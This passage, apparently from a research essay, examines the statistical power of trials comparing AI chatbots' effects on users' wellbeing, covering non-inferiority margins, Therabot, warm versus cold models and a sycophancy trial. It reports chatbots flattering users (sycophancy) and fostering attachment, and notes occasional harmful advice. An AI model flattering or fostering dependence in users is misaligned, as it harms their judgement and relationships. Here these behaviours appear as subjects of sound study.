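Actual head-to-head trials are about that weak. In *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions for mood, anxiety, and psychotic disorders* (2022), de Vries, Schoevers and colleagues analysed 256 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. They estimated each trial's power to detect the pooled effect in its own meta-analysis. Median power was 7% to 13% in trials that compared two active treatments, and 49% to 63% in trials whose control group was on a waitlist or received usual care. These figures include secondary outcomes,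 which the sample sizes were not planned for, so power on the main outcomes may have been somewhat higher. But power to detect a fixed difference of 0.40 SD was similar whatever the comparison group, so researchers had apparently not made head-to-head trials larger to allow for the smaller differences they should have expected.

Planning habits help to explain this. *Sample size, sample size planning, and the impact of study context* (Schuster, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) covers 78 trials of depression treatment published from 2013 to 2017. The median trial had 106 patients in total. The planned effects that researchers stated clustered around 0.5 SD, with no noticeable difference between trials with active and passive control groups. Funding and other practical circumstances predicted a trial's size better than its design did.

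Research on training health workers shows the same pattern. Naqvi and colleagues report that teaching methods typically outperform no teaching by 0.7 to 1.0 SD and differ from one another by 0.1 to 0.3 SD. Fewer than 1% of the studies in one review had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.2 SD.

### Why small trials exaggerate

Low power makes trials miss real differences, and it also distorts the differences they do find. With 22 people per group, the standard error is 0.30 SD, so a difference has to reach about 0.6 SD to be significant. If the true difference between two therapies is 0.2 SD, every significant result in favour of the better one overstates its advantage at least threefold. Trials that estimate the difference about correctly all report "no significant difference". Roughly one significant result in 23 will favour the worse therapy.

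In 2014 the statisticians Gelman and Carlin proposed that researchers designing a study estimate the risk of exaggerating an effect, which they called a Type M (magnitude) error, and the risk of getting its direction wrong, a Type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) cites their example of a study with 6% power. Its significant results would overstate the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would be in the wrong direction.

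Few studies are that weak, but exaggeration is common throughout medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) used 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database to estimate how much power trials had to detect treatments' true effects.

| Power to detect the true effect | Average exaggeration when the result is significant |
|---|---|
| 13% (the median trial) | 2.9 times |
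| 41% | 1.55 times |
| 85% | 1.09 times |

Researchers typically plan for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, and then the treatment turns out to do less than they hoped. The median of 13% therefore doesn't mean that most of them miscalculated. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that a result that only just reaches significance overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. They suggest correcting for this by shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount based on the results of similar trials.

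Some psychotherapy trials may have exaggerated the differences between therapies. *Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* examined head-to-head trials that had reported large differences, from 0.8 to 1.56 SD. The average was 1.1 SD, several times what pooled analyses find between therapies. A high average is expected because the researchers chose trials with large effects. But the groups averaged 21.8 patients, which is consistent with the effects coming partly from chance, and the raters judged more than half the trials to be of poor quality.

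Pooling trials does not fully solve the problem, because small trials with unremarkable results are less likely to be published. In the meta-analyses where de Vries and colleagues could compare adequately powered trials with underpowered ones, effects were about 20% smaller in the adequately powered trials.

Exaggerated effects can also mislead whoever runs the next trial. Tanboga describes how researchers take an inflated effect from a small study, calculate that a modest sample will be enough, and then fail to replicate the finding because the true effect is much smaller. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning from the lower end of the published interval. Anyone trying to confirm the exploratory *d* of 0.20 that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sycophantic AI would be wise to plan for 0.1 or less, which requires at least four times as many people as planning for 0.20.

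### Getting by with fewer people

The cheapest way to gain power is to use the scores that participants gave at the start. Most of the variation in a depression questionnaire comes from lasting differences between people, which have nothing to do with the assistant they used. If researchers know how each person scored beforehand, they can subtract the part of the final score that the first one predicts, and compare what is left. A method called analysis of covariance does this. If *r* is the correlation between first and final scores, it multiplies the necessary sample by

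1 − *r*²

With *r* = 0.7, 1 − *r*² is 0.51, so the required sample falls by almost half. Detecting 0.2 SD then takes about 200 people per group instead of 393, and detecting 0.05 SD takes about 3,200 instead of 6,280.

A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic for many measures. Walters, Jacques and colleagues collected 464 correlations from 20 trials in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment of patient-reported outcomes* (2019) and found an average of 0.50, which reduces the number of users needed by only 25%. The average for the PHQ-9 was 0.66, which gives a 44% reduction, but it is based on just six correlations. The reduction is slightly smaller in longer trials, because the correlation fell by about 0.003 for each month of follow-up.

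Researchers sometimes compare how much each group changed instead, which is less efficient. This multiplies the required number of users by 2 − 2*r*. At *r* = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the trial needs as many people as it would if the researchers ignored the first questionnaire. With a weaker correlation, it needs more.

Asking people more often also helps, because one bad day then affects their average score less. If all scores correlate at 0.7 with one another, averaging four follow-up questionnaires and adjusting for the first reduces the number of people needed to detect a difference of 0.2 SD to about 112 per group. The averaged result describes the whole period, so it could miss a harm that appears only in the last week. Schuster and colleagues found that only 10% to 20% of depression trials, depending on the definition, used such frequent measurement to gain power.

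Trials of assistants can avoid an increase in sample size that trials of therapy often need. Patients who share a therapist tend to have similar outcomes, so 20 patients of one therapist provide less information than 20 patients of 20 different therapists. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 20 patients per therapist and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the 393 people per group to 766. Trials in which users talk separately to copies of the same model don't need this correction, unless the researchers assign whole classrooms or workplaces to one assistant.

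### Showing that an assistant is no worse

If a company's new assistant is cheaper to run than the old one, the company may only need to show that users are no worse off with it, not that they are better off. A finding of "no significant difference" does not show this, yet Leichsenring (2015) observed that psychotherapy studies often claim equivalence without meeting the requirements for it.

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by treating the new assistant as worse until the confidence interval excludes a shortfall as large as the margin. An equivalence test applies the same rule at both ends of the interval, so it must also rule out a meaningful advantage, as Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues explain in *Equivalence and non-inferiority testing in psychotherapy research* (2018).

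Tanboga similarly distinguishes between trials that find no significant difference. He calls a result "negative" if it rules out a worthwhile benefit but not harm, and "neutral" only if it rules out both. A company whose new model gets a negative result knows that the model is not much better than the old one, but not whether it is worse.

A non-inferiority trial with a small margin needs as many users as a trial designed to detect an equally small effect. If the two assistants are identical, 80% power requires 15.7 divided by the square of the margin in each group, which is the earlier formula with the margin in place of *d*. A margin of 0.5 SD takes 63 people per group, 0.25 takes about 250, and 0.05 takes 6,280. An equivalence trial needs about a third more. The number rises steeply if the new assistant is slightly worse. With a margin of 0.1 and a true shortfall of 0.05, it rises from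 1,570 to 6,280 per group because only half the distance to the margin remains.

Researchers therefore have a reason to choose wide margins, and no accepted standard prevents them from doing so. Leichsenring and colleagues cite a review of 332 medical trials in which the median margin was 0.50 SD and only 12% of trials used 0.25 SD or less. Proposed margins in psychotherapy range from 0.24 to 0.60 SD.

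Suppose a new assistant leaves its users 0.2 SD worse off, which could push about 70,000 people per million above the usual PHQ-9 threshold. In a trial with a margin of 0.5 SD and 400 users per group, its maker could still call it "no worse" about 99 times out of 100.

The margin should be much smaller than the benefit it is meant to preserve. If therapy improves on ordinary care by about 0.3 SD, a margin of 0.25 SD would accept a treatment that had lost more than 80% of that benefit. Rief and Hofmann (2018) raise this objection in *Some problems with non-inferiority tests in psychotherapy research* and want new treatments to keep at least 90% of the expected effect. For a treatment after which patients improve by 0.5 SD, that means a margin of 0.05 SD. Leichsenring and colleagues reply that such a rule would make non-inferiority trials of psychotherapy virtually impossible. Rief and Hofmann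 respond in *Limitations of equivalence and noninferiority trials* that it is not ethically justifiable to recommend a treatment 10% or 20% less effective than the best one.

Leichsenring and colleagues are right about how large a psychotherapy trial can practically be, since no team is likely to treat 12,560 patients to compare two therapies. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot justify a small trial on the same grounds.

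The same dispute shows that one result can support two conclusions. In 2017 Leichsenring's group pooled trials comparing psychodynamic therapy with established treatments, using an equivalence margin of 0.25 SD. At the end of treatment, psychodynamic therapy was worse by 0.15 SD, with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.23, and the group concluded that the treatments were equivalent. Rief and Hofmann pointed out that the therapy was also significantly worse. Leichsenring and colleagues called this reading "simply wrong", but the interval excludes zero and also lies inside the margin, so both conclusions are compatible. Whether 0.15 SD matters depends on the margin, which a statistical test cannot determine. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.05 SD and was no longer significant.

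Rief and Hofmann also complain that careless trials are biased towards finding one treatment "no worse" than another. Missing data, poorly delivered treatment and extra treatment alongside the one being tested all make two groups look more alike. In one of their examples, 16% of patients responded to psychodynamic therapy and 22% to CBT, compared with the 53% that meta-analyses report for CBT. Leichsenring and colleagues say that the evidence does not support this concern.

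If half of each group ignores the assigned assistant and keeps using another chatbot, a true difference of 0.2 SD shrinks to about 0.1. This makes it harder for a company to show that its product is better, but easier to show that it is no worse. A non-inferiority claim should therefore come with usage records showing that people used the assistant they were assigned.

### Which differences are worth finding

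A company with a billion users could look for differences as small as 0.02 SD, since two groups of 39,000 would be fewer than one in 10,000 of its users. On the PHQ-9, that difference is a tenth of a point, which may be too small to matter.

The minimal important difference is the smallest change that a patient would consider worthwhile. Its size for depression is unsettled. Cuijpers's group suggested 0.24 SD, while *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults* mentions a proposal of 0.5 SD. If the SD is 5, these equal 1.2 and 2.5 points on the PHQ-9. Naqvi and colleagues cite half an SD as roughly what people can perceive on many health questionnaires. By either standard, someone choosing between two assistants could ignore an average difference of 0.05 SD, or a quarter of a point.

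An average difference of 0.05 SD might matter to a company choosing one assistant for a hundred million people. Suppose that 10% of them score above the PHQ-9 threshold and that scores follow a bell curve. Improving everyone's score by 0.05 SD would bring about 850,000 people below the threshold. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that a small change in risk across a whole population can prevent more disease than treating the few people at high risk. A small average change may also conceal large individual ones. If 5% of users get worse by a full SD and the rest stay the same, the average worsens by only 0.05 SD, but the affected users worsen by well over any minimal important difference.

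This second possibility is a good reason to look at how many people deteriorate. Multiplying the average by the number of users is harder to defend. Each of the 850,000 people was within a quarter of a point of the threshold and moved by a quarter of a point, which is not recovery from depression. The threshold makes a tiny change for everyone look like a large change for some.

Adding up the tiny changes directly avoids that mistake but raises a moral objection. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in great pain in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuers can free him immediately only if they interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint comparable to the technician's. On this view, a hundred million imperceptible improvements in mood cannot outweigh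 serious harm to a few people. A utilitarian would disagree, but would still need a reason to think that a quarter-point change on a questionnaire reflects a real improvement in anyone's experience.

The multiplication also assumes that an average measured in volunteers over a few weeks holds for everyone who uses the product, for as long as they use it. It magnifies the uncertainty too, since with 6,280 people per group, an estimate of 0.05 SD has an interval from about 0.015 to 0.085, and the 850,000 could therefore be between 260,000 and 1.4 million.

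Bias is a more serious problem, because larger samples do not reduce it. If one person in 20 likes assistant A enough to rate their own mood a full SD too high, A's average score rises by 0.05 SD even if A helps no one. Uneven dropout can also bias the comparison. Suppose 20% of each group leaves. A's leavers would have scored 0.25 SD worse than those who stayed with A, while B's leavers would have scored the same as those who stayed with B. Comparing only the people who stayed would overstate A's result relative to B's by 0.05 SD.

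Hiding from participants which assistant they have, and following up those who stop using it, would reduce these errors but probably not eliminate them. A difference much below 0.05 SD on a mood questionnaire is therefore hard to trust, even when it is highly statistically significant. Larger samples are more useful for outcomes that do not depend on how people feel about the product, such as hospital admissions.

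## How far assistants have differed in trials so far

The sceptic's first premise is that competently made assistants differ little in their average effect on users. Researchers have now run enough trials to check this roughly, but each trial's result depends on what the comparison group received. In depression research, CBT beat a waitlist by 0.78 standard deviations but beat most other therapies by almost nothing, and trials of chatbots could easily show the same pattern.

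### Chatbots against a waitlist

The best-known trial of this kind tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built to deliver therapy (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waitlist. Therabot users had better depression scores than the waitlist group by roughly 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is about as large as the benefit of cognitive behavioral therapy over a waitlist.

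Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The app's chatbot checks in on users' moods and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or arranging to see a friend. The study included 486 students at three American colleges, some of whom got the app while the rest waited. After six weeks, the students with the app reported 0.33 SD more positive emotion than those who waited. They also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative emotion did not differ significantly between the groups.

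These benefits are tentative. The researchers measured many outcomes, and the p-values for all six favourable trends lie between 0.02 and 0.05. Some of the app group's advantage also came from the waiting-list group getting worse, as its mindfulness declined over the term while the app group's held steady.

The two results cannot be used to rank the products, because they measure different things and because Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, while most of the students did not. The trials also cannot show whether either product does more than ChatGPT would have done. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of their effects may come from general engagement, such as feeling supported or sensing what the researchers hoped to find. Another chatbot might produce those effects just as well.

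### Chatbots against other activities

Trials with more demanding comparison groups have found smaller benefits. A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 tested a chatbot for new and expectant mothers in 400 participants over 12 months, far longer than the other trials described here. Anxiety scores in the two groups differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.96. If the SD is between 4 and 5 points, that interval extends about 0.2 SD either side of the estimate. It excludes a benefit as large as those in the waitlist trials, but a benefit of 0.1 SD is well within it.

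Smaller trials are more likely to miss real differences. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomised 183 people to study whether companion chatbots harm or replace human relationships. With that many people split into two equal groups, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 SD, before any adjustment for starting scores. A companion chatbot's average effect could be smaller than that and still be noticeably good or harmful.

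In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth chatted about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobbies group on a combined measure of well-being, in units close to a standard deviation. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

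In this comparison, talking to GPT-4o about a problem did people no more good than talking to it about gardening or football. The comparison does not show whether GPT-4o helps more than another assistant or no assistant. The advice did affect behaviour. About 76% of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who discussed hobbies.

The eight advice groups come closer to a comparison of assistants, because the researchers varied GPT-4o's instructions across them. Half of the participants used a version that had access to their personal details and questionnaire answers. Their well-being at follow-up was higher by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08). The researchers also compared a minimal prompt with one that was written with safety in mind and drew on methods such as CBT. They found no difference in well-being.

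The two groups in the comparison of prompts received almost equally safe advice, so there was little reason to expect their well-being to differ. GPT-4o rarely produced harmful advice under either prompt, and the safety prompt did not measurably reduce how often it did. A review found that 0.09% of its messages were potentially harmful, and a filter had replaced those before participants saw them.

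Luettgau and colleagues also found that between 6% and 8% of people in each group deteriorated, with no sign that the rate depended on the version. But with about 1,000 people on each side of the comparison of prompts, they would probably have missed a rise from 7% to 9%, which would mean 20,000 more people deteriorating among a million users.

### Small trials of one chatbot against another

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) directly compared two companies' products in a trial with 147 participants. One group was to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client works out small practical steps towards a goal. A second group was to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third group received nothing until the trial ended.

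| Comparison | Difference on the PHQ-9, in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against no chatbot | −0.47 | −0.84 to −0.11 |
| ChatGPT against no chatbot | −0.44 | −0.82 to −0.06 |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.46 to 0.39 |

Negative figures mean the first group's depression fell further. If ChatMind's makers had compared it only with no chatbot, they could have advertised a benefit of nearly half a standard deviation, and the public would not have known that a general-purpose chatbot appeared to do about as well.

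The last row is far from showing that the two products are equal. Its interval is compatible with either one being better by about 0.4 SD, which is more than the benefit of psychotherapy over ordinary care. Kuta planned the trial as a pilot, with enough people to detect an effect of 1.24 SD. More than a third of the participants did not complete the final questionnaire, and only 39% of the ChatMind group finished their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Participants also knew which product they had, so some of the advantage over no chatbot may reflect their expectations.

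An earlier trial compared two versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot without telling participants which one they were using. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave 81 people a version that used a language model to write some of its replies and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules. Woebot's maker ran the two-week trial in 2023. At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group correctly identified their version. This suggests that about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, so participants do not seem to have been able to tell the two apart.

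Users' replies indicated that the generative version of the chatbot understood the problem they had described 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Yet satisfaction averaged 23.5 for the generative version and 24 for the rule-based one on a scale from 8 to 32, and both groups rated their bond with the chatbot at 3.9 out of 5. Campellone and colleagues did not measure symptoms, and they say the trial was too small to test for differences. Based on the published averages, the difference in satisfaction is about −0.08 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.2.

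Another trial compared GPT-4 with and without supportive instructions in only 60 participants. Two groups of 30 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.72 SD, which is close to the advantage of psychotherapy over a waitlist. If a trial of that size finds no difference, people's beliefs about whether the assistants differ should barely change.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 981 people over four weeks. Its nine groups combined three ways of using the chatbot (text, a neutral chatbot voice or an engaging one) with three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

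Comparing two of the three modes puts about 327 people on each side. The minimum detectable difference (the smallest true difference that a trial has an 80% chance of finding) is then 0.22 SD, or perhaps 0.16 SD after adjusting for starting scores. The result is therefore evidence against moderate effects of voice and topic, but not against small ones. Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is a correlation because nobody assigned the extra use, and lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

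### Warm and cold versions of one model

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some of the most precise evidence on whether a difference between assistants affects users' welfare. It compared five versions of a model, ranging from cold to warm, with the unaltered model in the middle. About 400 people used each version. Half of the participants talked about emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated British policy. The researchers also gave half of the participants a version that remembered earlier conversations.

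Their main analysis compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones. They combined the questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) and one for social health (loneliness and contact with friends and family). After four weeks, the difference was 0.00 SD in emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health, in favour of the warm versions (interval −0.02 to 0.10). Memory made no detectable difference to either score.

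The interval also reveals how small a difference the trial could have found. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the standard error for emotional health is

0.05 / 1.96 ≈ 0.026

An 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors:

2.80 × 0.026 ≈ 0.07

The minimum detectable difference is therefore about 0.07 SD, or a third of a point on the PHQ-9 if its SD is 5. About 730 people on each side finished the trial. Without adjustment for first scores, a trial of that size could detect only differences of about 0.15 SD or more. For adjustment to lower that to 0.07 SD, people's first and final scores must have correlated at nearly 0.9, well above the average of 0.50 that Walters and colleagues found for single questionnaires. Combining several questionnaires makes a score steadier, which probably explains part of the difference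 between these correlations.

The trial detected one difference of about this size. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to politics, a difference of −0.06 SD (interval −0.11 to −0.01). This estimate only just reaches significance, so it is probably too large. Even so, the topic seems to have mattered at least as much as the model's warmth.

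Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. They also recruited 1,506 people who used the AI only once. The group that discussed politics for a month improved by 0.09 SD compared with those people, and the group that discussed emotions did not change detectably. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. The published interval for the improvement, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on 0.09, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.

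#### What did change

Warmth had clear effects on how people related to the AI. Participants rated the following on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions, in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
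| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for helpfulness. Most of the effects were strongest for the moderately warm version, because people tended to find the warmest one too warm.

Over the month, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week rose in every group, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues read growing sadness alongside falling enjoyment as a sign of dependency. This pattern was more common among people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations than among people who had neither, by about one person in 11.

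Attachment is not necessarily harmful in itself. Kirk and colleagues measured it with a single question about sadness that the week's conversations were over, which is a mild feeling. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the AI, but people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones. Average emotional health was also unchanged after a month of greater attachment. Attachment could still be an early sign of trouble if attached users later spend more time with the AI and less with friends, which a trial of this length might not reveal.

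#### How much the null result covers

The versions differed in sycophancy as well as tone. When Kirk and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on a slightly wider range of versions than the trial used, scores rose from 37% for the coldest version to 89% for the warmest. A company relying on those tests would have judged the cold versions much safer in behaviour, but the trial found no difference in average emotional health. If a gap that wide has no detectable effect over a month, smaller gaps in warmth between commercial assistants are unlikely to have a large effect under the same conditions.

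Participants had 21 conversations of five to ten minutes each, about two to three and a half hours in total, and the researchers chose the broad subject. These limits made the groups easy to compare, but they also blocked two of the most plausible ways for a warm assistant to affect people. Outside a trial, users might talk to it for longer and turn to it more often with emotional problems. The estimate of 0.00 SD is the effect of warmth when everyone uses the assistant about equally. A company releasing a warmer model would also need to know whether people use it more.

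### Flattering, neutral and challenging AI

Ibrahim and colleagues studied sycophancy itself in a three-week trial. They gave 1,364 American adults a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no AI. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned users' reasoning. The researchers asked participants with an AI to have 12 conversations with it about personal matters.

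The researchers chose subjects on which flattery could do harm, having participants discuss actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. They also made the neutral version unusually neutral by adding a second step that removed any validating language from its replies. If sycophancy affects people within three weeks, a trial like this should be more likely to show it than one that compares two ordinary products on everyday tasks.

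Ibrahim and colleagues named four primary outcomes in advance, and the sycophantic and neutral groups differed significantly on one. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group (*d* = 0.19). The groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

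The lower satisfaction with social life (*d* = 0.20) came from an exploratory measure. People in the two groups spent similar amounts of time with others (*d* = −0.03), so Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that the sycophantic AI had changed how people saw their social lives but not their behavior. They found no difference in emotional well-being among the three versions.

This trial is less precise than the one by Kirk and colleagues. With about 340 people per group, its minimum detectable difference is about 0.21 SD before adjusting for starting scores. The interval for the fall in satisfaction is roughly 0.05 to 0.35, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. The interval for time spent with others is roughly −0.18 to 0.12. People could therefore still have withdrawn slightly from friends, and the claim that only perceptions changed goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

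The comparison also doesn't show which version changed people's satisfaction with their friends. Users of the sycophantic AI may have become less satisfied, or users of the neutral AI may have become more satisfied after considering the other person's side. The neutral version would be preferable on this measure in either case, but only the first would mean that sycophancy does harm.

Ibrahim and colleagues favour the explanation that satisfaction fell because people contrasted the AI with other humans. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13. Statistically, the smaller gap accounts for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers did not assign people to feel more or less understood, and growing unhappy with friends could itself make someone feel better understood by a chatbot.

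A separate experiment gives the explanation some support. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a problem once with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then asked what they expected from a conversation with someone close to them. The sycophantic group expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). In a further study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants put more blame on the person they were in conflict with.

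On the most cautious reading, sycophancy probably makes people somewhat more willing to take personal problems to an AI and may make them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Whether it changes their mood or their time with friends by about 0.1 SD is unknown. To confirm the effect on social satisfaction, a trial would need to name it as a primary outcome and include several times as many people.

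### Which null results are informative

Most of these comparisons found no significant difference, but some are far better evidence of similarity than others. For any of them, the minimum detectable difference is 0.71 times the full width of the 95% interval.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Difference and 95% interval, in SD | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | With and without personal details | Well-being | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.05 |
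| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold | Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.07 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold | Social health | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | 0.09 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic and neutral | Feeling understood by people | −0.08 (about −0.23 to 0.07) | 0.21 |
| Campellone and colleagues | Generative and rule-based | Satisfaction with the chatbot | −0.08 (about −0.4 to 0.2) | 0.44 |
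| Kuta | ChatMind and ChatGPT | Depression | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) | 0.61 |

The estimated differences are all close to zero, but the minimum detectable difference is about twelve times as large in the last row as in the first. Only the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues can rule out, or nearly rule out, an average difference of 0.10 SD. The results of the two smallest trials are compatible with one chatbot being much better than the other.

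The precise results support the sceptic's first premise within limits. Large changes in a model's warmth made almost no difference to average emotional health among the general public over about a month, when use was equal. This fits the history of psychotherapy, where competent treatments also had similar average effects.

Assistants have differed more when the outcome was close to the trait that researchers changed. Making a model warmer increased people's attachment to it, and making it sycophantic made them more willing to bring it their problems. Marcus and colleagues similarly found that psychotherapy treatments differed on the symptoms they targeted and hardly at all on other measures. Anyone who regards attachment to a chatbot as harmful in itself can already say that assistants differ in outcome, but the trials have not shown such a difference in mood or loneliness.

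The trials also tested one trait at a time, while commercial assistants differ in many. Suppose one product is better than another in four respects, each improving well-being by 0.04 SD. No trial in the table could reliably detect any of those effects alone, but if they add up, the products differ by 0.16 SD. Differences in opposite directions could equally well cancel out. Trials of single traits, no matter how precise, therefore cannot establish that whole products are equivalent.

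### What remains untested

None of the comparisons between versions of a chatbot lasted longer than four weeks, and the results were still changing when the trials ended. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions' lead in engagement was shrinking by about 0.36 points per conversation. At that rate, the lead would have disappeared after roughly 11 more conversations, or about two weeks. People might then have gradually stopped using the warm versions, or kept using them out of habit. The one 12-month trial, of the chatbot for mothers, did not compare two assistants.

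The trials also provide little evidence about vulnerable people. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or a recent suicide attempt, and Kuta excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment. The three largest trials of advice, warmth and sycophancy recruited from the general public through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Therabot's participants had clinical symptoms, but its trial compared it with a waitlist rather than another assistant.

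Researchers sometimes look for vulnerable groups within a general sample. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence that the effects of sycophancy on their primary outcomes depended on people's social networks, agreeableness or trust in AI. But comparing an effect between two halves of a sample doubles the standard error, so a trial that can detect an overall difference of 0.21 SD can detect a difference in effect between halves only if it is at least about 0.42 SD. Such a trial would probably miss an effect that was twice as large in isolated people as in everyone else.

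The trials also tested old models. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues used one from November 2024, although they ran their experiments in 2026. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the leading models even at the time. Newer models reinforce delusions far less often in Transluce's simulations, so they may be safer for some users. But users may also become more attached to them. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored a little over halfway between their unaltered version of Llama and their moderately warm version, which produced the most attachment.

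Of these researchers, only Kuta has compared products from two companies, and one of those was a specialised therapy app. A trial of two general assistants would have to let people use them for work, homework and idle questions as well as for personal problems. The assistants might affect users' lives mainly through those other uses, for example by saving someone an hour a day or giving them bad advice about a debt. Questionnaires about mood and loneliness would capture such effects only indirectly.

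## Researcher allegiance and who runs the trials

Woebot's maker ran the trial that compared two versions of Woebot, and employees of Flourish helped to run the trial of Flourish. Testing one's own therapy has long been common in psychotherapy research, and trials tend to favour the therapy that the researchers prefer. The sceptic's third premise, that differences follow the researchers' preferences, comes from this pattern.

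*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) points out that researcher allegiance of this kind usually extends to the theory behind the treatment. A psychologist who has taught CBT for twenty years may sincerely expect it to beat psychodynamic therapy, and may unknowingly design a trial that favours it.

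Researcher allegiance differs from fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. It also differs from a financial conflict of interest, since a professor who owns no shares can believe passionately in a treatment, and an employee can privately doubt the company's product. Therapist allegiance is the preference of whoever delivers the treatment. A neutral researcher could introduce it by hiring CBT therapists to deliver both CBT and its rival. Publication bias concerns which results are published, and it would exist even if nobody cared which therapy won, because journals are more likely to publish significant results.

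### How closely results follow preferences

In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. They rated the researchers' allegiance in three ways: by inferring it from published reports (the usual method), by asking colleagues who knew the researcher well, and by asking the researchers themselves. Each rating correlated with which treatment did better, and the three together explained 69% of the variance in outcomes, which is the most quoted figure on researcher allegiance.

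Researchers' beliefs account for an estimated 69% of the variation in trial results (which treatment won, and by how much), not 69% of what happens to patients. That estimate is probably too high. The sample was small, and people rated the researchers' allegiance after the trials were over. A researcher whose favourite therapy has just won may remember having been more enthusiastic about it than they were.

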